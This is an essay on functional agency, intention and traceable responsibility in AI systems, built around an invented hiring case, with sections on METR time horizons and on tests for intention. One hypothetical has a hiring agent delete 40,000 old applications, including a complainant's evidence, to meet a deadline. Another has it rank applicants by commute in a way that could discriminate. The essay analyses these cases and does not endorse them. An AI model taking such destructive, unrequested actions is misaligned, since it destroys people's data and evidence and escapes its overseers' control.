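# Functional agency, moral agency and traceable responsibility in AI systems

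## Agents, responsibility and a hiring case

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, over many steps, towards a goal that someone gave it. Such a system has functional agency, meaning it can pursue a goal, choose means and act on the world without step-by-step input, whatever goes on inside it. A being has moral agency if it can act for moral reasons and others can fairly hold it responsible for what it does. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how far machines can have functional agency without moral agency, and about who is responsible when such a machine causes harm. Problems of responsibility arise even with software that only gives advice.

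*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives an invented hiring case in two versions. In the simpler one, Herbert, an HR executive with final authority over his company's hiring, interviews the candidates, ranks them himself and signs off on the choice. He offers a job to Abigail and turns down April. April complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel concludes that Herbert was responsible for the discrimination.

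The other version, which Kozlovski takes over from Baum and colleagues (2022), adds a decision support system, that is, software whose output serves as advice to the person who has to decide. The system recommends excluding April, and Herbert excludes her. The recommendation comes from a bias against Black women. But the system has accreditation, Herbert has good grounds for thinking it free of such bias, and he cannot see the reasoning behind its output. With the parties that a real case would have, the work divides like this:

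- The provider (the organisation that builds or supplies an AI system) chose the data and the training objective, tested the product and sold it.
- The deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use, here Herbert's company) bought it and gave it a place in the hiring process.
- Herbert read the recommendation and rejected April, though he had the authority to keep her in.
- The system turned April's application into a recommendation.

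### What "responsible" can mean

In the 1960s the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Joel Feinberg each listed the different senses of "responsible". Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, complains that many later philosophers still switch between these senses to suit their arguments. Writing on AI is at least as prone to this, and Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's list to avoid it. For any incident, they ask which actor is responsible, in which sense, and for which part of what happened.

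Causal responsibility is the least demanding sense of responsibility. An actor has it by being a cause of the outcome, even a minor one. Porter and colleagues use the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. April's application, the biased model, the company's decision to use it and Herbert's readiness to follow it together suffice for her rejection, but would not if any one of them were removed. The provider, the company, Herbert and the software are therefore all causes. This holds even if April would also have lost the job on a fair ranking, so the test improves on simply asking whether the outcome would have happened anyway.

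Causing an outcome does not settle whether an agent is to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a man who flips a switch and causes an explosion he had no reason to expect. We may well excuse him, even though he caused it.

Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. A lawyer has responsibilities to a client in this sense before anything has gone wrong. Herbert has the task of filling the post and a duty to treat the applicants fairly. The system also has a task, producing recommendations, but on Porter and colleagues' account it has no duties, because an AI system cannot bear moral or legal ones. They also propose criteria for judging whether a role is reasonable to give someone. The role should be clearly described, suit the context, be possible for the person to carry out in practice, and not conflict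 with their other duties. Suppose the company had told Herbert to catch any bias in the system's output. He could not do this from a single recommendation with no reasons attached, so the assignment seems impracticable, however clearly the company described it.

Kozlovski further separates moral responsibility into parts by asking what the panel in the simpler version could have meant by its verdict.

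The panel could have meant accountability, that Herbert is a fit target of blame or sanction (or, in other cases, praise). That implies that he had the relevant knowledge and control and has no good excuse. Or the panel could have meant answerability, that others can ask Herbert to explain and justify the decision because he ran the interviews, made the ranking and had sole discretion. His explanation might then help to settle whether he is also accountable. Or the panel could have meant attributability, the sense in which an act expresses the agent's own values and commitments. On this last reading, the panel judged Herbert to be a man who discriminates, not just one who did so on one occasion.

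The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished accountability from attributability. He pointed out that holding people accountable involves making demands on them and treating them worse when they fail, which raises questions of fairness. An act can clearly reveal someone's values even when the circumstances in which those values formed give us a reason to blame the person less.

Kozlovski argues that once the system is involved, Herbert is not responsible in any of the three senses. He is not accountable for the discrimination because he did not know he was discriminating. The exclusion is not attributable to him because it did not stem from any commitment of his. And he cannot explain why the system made the recommendation it did, so Kozlovski considers him effectively a messenger.

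The conclusion about answerability seems too hasty. Gardner treats basic responsibility as the ability to offer a justification or an excuse, which can be a bad one as long as it is intelligible as a reason. Herbert can give such a reason for following the recommendation, namely that the system was accredited and he trusted it, but he cannot account for the low opinion of April that he passed on. So he seems answerable for relying on the system, even if not for the discriminatory content of its advice. Whether he is also to blame depends on what his approval involved.

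Liability is a legal duty to pay or make good. *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on the framework of Porter and colleagues, lists financial compensation, subjection to a legal order, and punishment among its forms. Liability often rests on fault. The 2006 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives Feinberg's analysis of such fault: the act caused the harm, the agent intentionally or negligently made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm was of the kind that the act made likely. But the same edition describes strict liability, under which the claimant does not have to show fault. In *Culpability and Compensation*, Steel calls it almost undeniable that English private law does not require moral culpability for liability to compensate, though he adds that culpability still has a significant effect on that liability.

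A company may therefore owe April money, under a suitable law, even if no individual in it deserves blame. It may even owe money for something it did not cause. *What's my role?* notes that one can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, and the standard example is an employer who pays for an employee's wrong. So Porter and colleagues' statement that causal responsibility is a necessary condition of legal liability is too strong. A court order to pay April would settle liability but could leave the other questions about her rejection unresolved.

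### Control and knowledge

Blaming someone fairly for a harm requires more than showing that they caused it. The 2020 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection that gives the person some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose how to act. Kozlovski names only knowledge and control as the standard conditions, which is enough for most purposes if control includes some freedom to choose.

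In the case as told, Herbert had control because he could have kept April in the running. If a company rule forbade HR staff to depart from the system's recommendations, his signature would still be among the causes of the rejection, but most of the control would move to whoever wrote the rule. Something like this has happened in public administration. The 2020 entry describes how large agencies automated decisions on student loans, speeding tickets and tax returns. This took discretion away from the officials who used to deal with citizens and gave it to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into algorithms.

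Herbert falls short on knowledge because he knew that he was rejecting April but not that he was discriminating against her, although the rejection and the discrimination were the same act. Someone can be responsible for an act described in one way and have an excuse for it described in another, which is why the formulation that Kozlovski borrows from Baum and colleagues requires the agent to have been in a position to know the action "under relevant descriptions".

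The phrase about being in a position to know also matters. Ignorance excuses Herbert only because the case stipulates that his trust in the system was justified. If he had many earlier complaints about the same software on file, he should have known, or at least have asked.

Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge blame requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes standards ranging from awareness that one's conduct is wrong, all things considered, to a mere capacity to become aware of the features that make it wrong. The more awareness a standard requires, the more people it excuses. The case is designed so that Herbert has an excuse under most of these standards, because the system hides what he would need to notice.

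Judges in several US states have been in roughly the same position as Herbert. They used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions, and a 2016 investigation reported that the scores predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. The 2020 entry leaves open whether those findings were correct and draws attention to another, that the algorithm was proprietary and the judges did not fully understand how it arrived at its probabilities.

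Control and knowledge can also end up with different people. Herbert controlled the decision about April but knew little about the model. The provider's engineers presumably knew far more about it, but they had no say in the decision and may never have heard of April.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

"Autonomy" has two meanings, and a company in this position blurs them if it replies that the system acted autonomously. In computer science, as the 2020 entry explains, autonomy tends to mean a robot's or program's ability to perform complex tasks independently, in unpredictable environments and for extended periods. In Kantian moral philosophy, it is a rational agent's capacity to give itself the moral law, which means acting on principles it has reflected on and endorsed.

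Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, call it a category mistake to confuse autonomy in the engineering sense with autonomy in Kant's sense, and they hold that no current AI system has the latter. Herbert's tool is not very autonomous even in the engineering sense, since it only makes recommendations. If the company upgraded it to screen applications for weeks and send rejection letters that nobody signs, it would be autonomous in that sense. But the upgrade would not make it any clearer whether the tool has, or could have, a principle about treating applicants fairly.

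Medsker and Virmani worry that the confusion stops people looking for the human decisions behind a failure, such as who set the system's permissions, designed its training or authorised its use, because an appeal to autonomous behaviour sounds like a complete explanation. That seems right. They also claim that what looks like a system deciding is always the result of objectives and constraints that humans chose. This is true up to a point, but Porter and colleagues stress that machine learning lets a system reach goals without explicit instructions, which makes its outputs harder to foresee than those of ordinary software. People at the provider chose a dataset, an objective and a set of tests, and the combination produced the bias, probably without anyone there choosing to disfavour Black women. An investigator who looks for human choices behind April's rejection will find many, but may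 not find anyone who chose or foresaw the harm.

### Agents, patients and persons

Three further terms come up in arguments about the status of AI systems. A moral agent can act for moral reasons, and others can fairly hold it responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as having rights and duties of its own.

Herbert and April are moral agents, moral patients and legal persons. A newborn child is a moral patient and a legal person, but not yet a moral agent. Herbert's company is a legal person. Porter and colleagues say the prevailing view in philosophy is that it is also a moral agent, although they think its agency ultimately reduces to that of its members. They write that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, and that the dominant view is that they are not moral agents either. Philosophers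 give various reasons for this view, such as that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. Porter and colleagues' reason is that AI systems do not act voluntarily, since they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do.

Companies pose a problem for this view. If a company can be morally responsible, then being human is not a requirement, and Courtenage (2023) asks in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* why a machine could not be responsible too.

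Writers also use these terms differently. Medsker and Virmani credit the contrast between agents and patients to the philosopher Luciano Floridi and say current AI systems are patients at most. Yet Floridi and J.W. Sanders argued in 2004 that some artificial agents should count as moral agents. They compared these agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which we correct and train without thinking them morally responsible. They called the artificial agents accountable in the sense that people can modify or delete a system that behaves badly, which is not what someone asking whether Herbert is accountable has in mind.

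Two claims remain to be tested. The first is that functional agency does not bring moral agency with it, so a system could plan, choose its means and act on its own for hours without being fairly open to blame. The second is that responsibility must therefore be traceable to people or organisations, so that for an outcome like April's rejection, it is possible to find who answers for it and for which of their choices. The second claim does not follow from the first without further argument. If the system is not responsible for what happened to April, perhaps the company is, or the provider, or Herbert after all, but it could also turn out that nobody is.

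## Functional agency: acting without continuous input

Functional agency requires a goal, a choice of means and some effect on the world. A ball rolling down a hill does not pursue the bottom as a goal, because it stays put if a rock stops it halfway. A system chooses its means if it selects one of several possible actions based on the circumstances, without a person having made the choice beforehand. It must also affect something outside itself, though sending an email is enough. A person may still set the goal and check the result, as long as the system handles the steps in between.

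Functional agency does not depend on what goes on inside a system, so calling it an agent does not require knowing what it believes or wants. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) take the same view in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They give the example of a robot that navigates a room and carries out complex tasks there without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

### Three criteria for an agent

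Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed a more abstract test. They describe a system by its state, meaning the current values of its properties, and by the rules under which that state changes. An agent has to meet three criteria:

- Interactivity: it changes state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy: it can also change state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: the rules by which it changes state can themselves change.

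"Autonomy" has a much weaker meaning here than in engineering or Kant's philosophy, since even a ticking clock counts as autonomous. None of the criteria involves a goal, so the test only partly matches functional agency.

Whether a system counts as a functional agent depends on which of its properties one looks at. Floridi and Sanders call a set of observables a level of abstraction, where an observable is a feature one chooses to record, together with its possible values. A mechanic and an insurer inspecting the same car work at different levels, because the mechanic records the engine's condition and the insurer records the car's market value.

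Menace, a machine that learns noughts and crosses, shows how much the level matters. Donald Michie described it in 1961 and built it out of matchboxes. Each of its roughly 300 boxes stands for a position in which Menace has to move, and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads picked during the game. After a draw, the operator puts each bead back with one extra of the same colour, and after a win, with three extra. Over many games the losing moves disappear from the boxes.

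Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and make moves that the position does not dictate. At this level Menace is interactive and autonomous but shows no sign of learning. Someone who watches a long tournament sees its play change, so at that level Menace meets all three criteria and counts as an agent. But someone who opens the boxes and reads the operator's instructions finds that the same rule has applied from the start and only the number of beads has changed. At this level Menace is not adaptive, so it is not an agent.

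Some levels suit a given purpose better than others, so agency is not a matter of taste. A level that hides the code is natural for most commercial software, since its users cannot inspect the code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, insists that the designer's view must be considered too. It argues that this view reveals a difference between a human being and a program that runs on a table of instructions it cannot modify. The paper concludes that the designer bears full responsibility for what the program does, but the difference alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

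Both views are useful in the hiring case. Suppose the provider retrained Herbert's tool every month on the company's own decisions. Herbert would see the tool's standards shift, while the engineers would see a single, unchanged training procedure. Herbert's view is the right one for deciding how closely to watch the tool, but investigators would need the engineers' view to find out who chose what.

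### Four systems compared

The criteria give the following results for four familiar kinds of system. A "fixed" language model means one whose training has ended and whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, no longer change.

| System | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, it responds to the temperature | No, every switch on or off is such a response | No |
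| Chess program | Yes, it replies to moves | Yes, if it goes on searching while the opponent thinks | Only if it goes on learning from its games |
| Fixed language model | Yes, it replies to prompts | Hardly, since it does nothing between prompts | Depends on the level |
| Tool-using AI agent | Yes, it responds to instructions and to the results of its own actions | Yes, it can take many steps after one instruction | Depends on the level |

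Even the thermostat's result can change depending on what an observer records. An observer who records the heating but not the temperature sees the heating come on at three in the morning for no visible reason, so the thermostat looks autonomous.

A language model raises the same problem as Menace. If a user puts three examples of a house style into a prompt, the model will often write its next answer in that style, as if it had acquired a new rule. But an engineer sees the same parameters applied to a longer text. A tool-using agent looks even more adaptive, because it can save notes or write programs that shape what it does later. An engineer could still describe it as a fixed model working on a changing record.

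The agent can act without further input from a person, which is the kind of independence that functional agency requires. Most of its steps still respond to stimuli, such as error messages or search results.

### How an agent arrives at its means

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers combine it with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. Suppose Herbert's company replaces its old tool with an agent of this kind. A run might go as follows:

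1. Goal. The company enters an instruction to invite twenty suitable applicants to interview by Friday. The scaffold passes this to the model with a list of tools, including the applicant database and an email account.
2. Plan. The model produces a plan to read the applications, compare them with the job description and invite the best twenty.
3. Tool call. The model outputs a database query in a set format, which the scaffold recognises and runs.
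4. Observation. The scaffold adds the result to the model's input. There are 900 applications, and 300 of them meet every requirement in the job description.
5. Revised plan. The model runs again on the longer input. Nothing in the job description helps to get from 300 to twenty, and the new plan ranks the applicants by how close they live to the office, on the assumption that people with short commutes stay longer.

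The loop then returns to the third step with a query for home addresses and continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the run reaches a time or text limit.

At the fifth step, the agent chooses a means that nobody specified. The company gave it a number and a deadline, and the provider built the loop, but neither mentioned commuting. In a city whose neighbourhoods divide along ethnic lines, the new ranking could exclude April again. The agent's choice of means fits a definition from Shavit and colleagues (2023), one of several that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, which describes agentic systems as ones that take actions towards goals "without their behavior having been specified in advance".

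People still limited the means the agent could choose from. If the company had kept home addresses out of the database, the agent could not have ranked anyone by them. The loop also doesn't settle whether choosing this ranking amounts to intending it, since functional agency requires only that the system arrived at the ranking without a person supplying it.

The agent in this example is the model and scaffold together. Without the scaffold, the same model would have returned a plan as text and stopped. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one model can be a very different agent depending on its tools and surroundings.

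### Are the criteria too cheap?

If a set of matchboxes can be an agent, then so can a spam filter that learns from its user, or a heating system that learns when people get home. Calling a new AI system an agent would then tell us very little. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, raises the same objection to another broad set of criteria, which require an agent to be distinct from its surroundings and to actively regulate its interactions with them according to its own goals or norms. Longin holds that every AI system meets these criteria, and that a biological cell can too.

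Donald Davidson's influential theory of action is stricter, but like the broad theory, it fails to separate AI systems from one another. It counts something as an action only if the agent does it intentionally, for reasons, and if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Longin argues that no AI system meets this standard, so the theory puts the hiring agent in the same class as a thermostat.

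Longin responds by treating agency as a matter of degree, with further sets of criteria between the two extremes. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, also reject a single threshold and recommend studying the aspects of agency separately. On this approach, a thermostat or a matchbox machine may have a little agency, and the useful question is how much more the hiring agent has.

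Low standards for agency do the most harm when being called an agent has important consequences. Floridi and Sanders are open to this objection because they claim that systems which meet their criteria can be moral agents. Calling a system a functional agent assigns it no blame or duties. Functional agency also requires a choice of means, which an ordinary thermostat lacks because the temperature and the setting together determine what it does.

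Some critics think even this modest notion claims too much. Floridi later described AI as "agency without intelligence", meaning roughly that a system can act successfully without understanding what it is doing. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) finds this description of how AI functions valuable, but considers it a category mistake to say that a language model autonomously pursues goals. Fenoglio thinks commitments and accountability belong to the humans in the exchange, and that greater capability alone would not transfer them to the machine.

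One can accept Fenoglio's argument and still say that the hiring agent pursues a goal in the functional sense. If the email account stops working, the agent may well look for another way to reach the applicants, and someone who knows its goal can predict this. This prediction does not assume that the agent has any commitment, so the argument seems to bear on moral agency much more than on functional agency.

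### Degrees along four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel work out the idea of degrees in the most detail. They grade AI agents along four dimensions:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. It runs from level 0, where the system can only do what a person dictates, to level 5, where it performs all its tasks without oversight.
- Efficacy is the power to change an environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is.
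- Goal complexity starts with a single goal that the system pursues fairly directly. Further up, the system breaks a goal into many subgoals and balances them, and at the top it also generates goals of its own.
- Generality concerns the range of tasks and domains, from narrow assistants to general-purpose systems.

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. A thermostat may run unattended for years, which makes it highly autonomous, but its goal is very simple. A chess program deals with far more complexity but can only play chess. Herbert's original tool performs one task under his oversight, which puts it at about level 1 for autonomy. The hiring agent would be nearer level 4, where a system performs all its tasks alone in certain circumstances and people step in otherwise. According to the paper, this kind of gain has a drawback, because a system becomes more autonomous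 only as people direct or oversee it less.

Efficacy is harder to grade. The scheme distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which the system affects the outside world only through people. The original tool is mediated because it reaches applicants only through Herbert. But the hiring agent sends real rejections without going through a person and handles no physical objects, so it fits none of the three classes well. Software that trades on financial markets is hard to classify for the same reason, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it to illustrate high efficacy. They present the scheme as initial guidance that needs refinement, and it seems obvious to start with software that acts directly on accounts and records.

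### Measuring how much a system can do alone

The thermostat also shows that the time a system runs unattended is a poor measure of its agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate.

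METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%. The agent's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

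A time horizon of 16 hours therefore does not mean that a system worked alone for 16 hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Figures for actual running time are harder to find. In late 2025, Anthropic said that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* This is a company's description of its own product, and it does not show how often such runs succeed.

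Time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) put at roughly 16 hours. METR warned at the time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using.

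The problem was a shortage of hard tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the model's limit. In January, METR had 228 tasks, and only 31 of them took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Once a model completes many of the longest tasks, too few failures remain to show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 100. Lee reports that the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

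The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain, and this probably inflates the time horizons of the best models. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update on 20 November 2026, and its title also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, from the news site The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 16-hour warning applied to the older tasks,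 so it does not automatically discredit the new result, but the human times for the longest new tasks also appear to be estimates.

These results come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The older tasks all have a clear goal and a result that a computer can check. Horizons can be much shorter in other areas, such as 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a system operates a computer by looking at the screen (METR, 2026).

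The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. The argument is based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It is compatible with METR's measurements, since work inside a company is messier than a test with a fixed goal and an automatic check. The hiring agent's assignment is also messy, because no program can check whether twenty applicants are "suitable". A week-long horizon on software tasks is therefore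 weak evidence that the agent could run a hiring round well without Herbert.

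## Intention: choosing a means and meaning to act

The hiring agent chose a means when it ranked applicants by their commute, but it is less clear that the agent meant to do so. A chess program chooses a move every turn, and most people would hesitate to say it intends to make that move.

The difference matters because intention affects blame. Herbert's company would think worse of an employee who shredded files to destroy evidence than of one who threw them out to make room.

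Suppose the company asks the hiring agent for a summary of this year's applications by noon. The database also holds 40,000 applications from earlier years, which slow queries so much that the summary would take until evening. The agent deletes the older applications and finishes in twenty minutes. One of them was April's, which she needed as evidence for her complaint. Did the agent intend to delete the applications, and did it intend to deprive April of her evidence?

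### Intentions as parts of plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed his planning theory in the 1980s, against the view that an intention is just a combination of beliefs and desires. Herbert can want both to see a film tonight and to go to the gym, even if he only has time for one. Once he intends to see the film, he has settled how he will spend the evening and won't reopen the question without a reason. He also has to rule out conflicting plans, such as meeting a friend at the gym, and work out the means, such as where to get a ticket.

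Bratman identifies intentions by these roles, so a machine could in principle have a state that plays them. An investigator could read the agent's log to find out whether it had such a state. Suppose the agent wrote a plan to delete the old records and then run the summary. If it intended the deletion in Bratman's sense, it should have stopped comparing ways to speed up the query, looked up how to delete records in bulk, and dropped any later step that needed the old records. A log showing these changes would be good evidence of an intention. But if the agent deleted the records and then tried to calculate last year's average from them, there would be little reason to credit it with a plan, despite what it wrote.

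The agent's plan is also fragile because it exists largely as text that the scaffold passes back to the model at each step. If the scaffold cuts that text to save space, the agent may lose the commitment. A person who loses a diary, by contrast, usually remembers some of what they meant to do.

Bratman compared two bombers. One attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill children in the school next door. The other kills the children to terrorise the enemy. Only the terror bomber would have to change his plan if the children left the school. In the case of April's evidence, the agent is like the factory bomber, because it would have had no reason to act differently if April had kept a copy of her application.

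### The intentional stance

In Daniel Dennett's account, to take the intentional stance towards a system is to predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs, desires and goals and acted rationally on them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts his example of a chess program. It is usually more practical to predict the program's next move by treating it as wanting to protect its queen than by working through its physical or technical details.

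The stance works well for the hiring agent. If we assume that it intends to finish by noon, we can predict that it will try something else if the database blocks the deletion, such as copying this year's applications to a separate file. Assuming that it also wanted to harm April doesn't make its behaviour any easier to predict. So on this account too, the agent intended the deletion but not the loss of her evidence.

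Researchers disagree about what this attribution implies. Freire and colleagues treat the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature, and they find no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them. Dennett made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. On this view, there is no further question about whether the agent *really* intended to delete the records.

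### A causal test for intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention precisely enough for use in calculations. Under their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

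Suppose that, for the hiring agent, a summary by noon is worth 1, a late one is worth 0, and nothing else counts. Deleting the records scores 1. The table gives the score for leaving the records alone under different guarantees.

| What is certain to happen anyway | Score for leaving the records alone | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | |
| The old records disappear | 1 | Yes |
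| April has no evidence | 0 | No |

If a colleague were about to clear out the old records, the agent could leave them alone and still finish on time. The agent therefore intended to get rid of the records as a means to meeting the deadline. April's lack of evidence would not speed up the summary, so it was not a means to meeting the deadline.

Sometimes an outcome is only part of an agent's reason for acting. If old emails also slowed the database down, the agent might have to clear both the emails and the applications to finish by noon, and guaranteeing only one of these would not be enough. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the alternative as good, and count every outcome in that set as intended.

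The definition captures what lawyers call direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome, at least as a means. Indirect intent covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the deaths of passengers when someone blows up a plane for the insurance money. If the agent noted in its log that April's complaint depended on her record, a lawyer could argue that the agent indirectly intended the loss of her evidence.

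All this depends on what the agent believes and values, which is hard to discover in a real system. So Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, in which they fix an outcome in advance and check whether the agent then acts differently. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's message already mentioned a banana, but carried on when the message mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but did not intend "apple".

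In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Or the mention of C-4 may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against being harmless, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

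The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat leaves the heating off if the room is certain to stay warm, so by this standard it seems to intend the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems. They prove that it agrees with their original definition if the agent makes the best choice under every change to its surroundings and switches to a different choice only when that choice is strictly better. They argue that GPT-4 roughly approximates such an agent, but say it is unclear how far language models fit the description.

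An investigator could still rerun the hiring agent's task on a copy of the database that answers queries quickly. If the agent now left the old records alone, that would be evidence that it had deleted them for speed.

### The sampling argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack the kind of agency that responsibility requires, even if it is useful to describe them as having intentions. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

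1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which actions express commitments that the agent can answer for.
2. An agent can bear commitments only if it has intrinsic intentionality and is capable of self-attributed action.
3. Such agency is the form of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, lack both intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action.
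5. Therefore, these systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

"Intentionality" is a technical term here for being about something. When someone sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to that person. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Self-attributed action means regarding one's actions as one's own and being able to endorse or disown them.

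Keshet argues that responsibility requires commitment by contrasting someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during a seizure. The contrast shows that bodily movement alone isn't enough for blame, but many cases fall between these two. For example, we blame people for forgetting to make a backup, and it is hard to say what commitment the forgetting expresses. Functionalists can accept that responsibility requires commitment anyway, because they define mental states by their causal roles. On their view, a commitment would be any state that does what commitments do.

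Functionalists have more reason to object to the requirement of intrinsic intentionality. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about the causal organisation between input and output, so this answers only a crude version of their view. Keshet also cites Bratman in support of the requirement, although Bratman identifies intentions by their role. And since Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, some physical systems must have it and others not, but the contrast between a person and a thermometer is not enough to determine which.

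The premise about free will is mostly a matter of definition. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one. Keshet argues that the resulting variation between runs is not choice, because randomness does not make an action anyone's own. That is right, but randomness doesn't prevent an action from being someone's own. A person who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants still means to eat at whichever one comes up. Operators can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and doing so presumably would not change whether the model was an agent.

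Keshet's argument rests largely on the claim that transformers lack intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. Keshet points out that training rewards a model for predicting text, and that a model that learns only from text relates symbols to other symbols, without contact with the things they stand for. The same model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. Keshet thinks the same is true of models that write out their reasoning, because they produce each step in the same way.

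Some evidence suggests that prediction can teach a model more than relations between words. Freire and colleagues describe a model that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, yet developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed. Freire and colleagues caution that such findings do not show understanding in the human sense. A functionalist would still ask why the representation should not count as being about the board.

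### Evidence that models plan ahead

Keshet also says that a model does not evaluate alternatives or commit to an outcome when it generates text. Producing one token at a time does not prove this, because a system can write one word at a time while planning for a later one.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, were active for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also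 inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed them in the rest, or the model may sometimes choose words without planning them.

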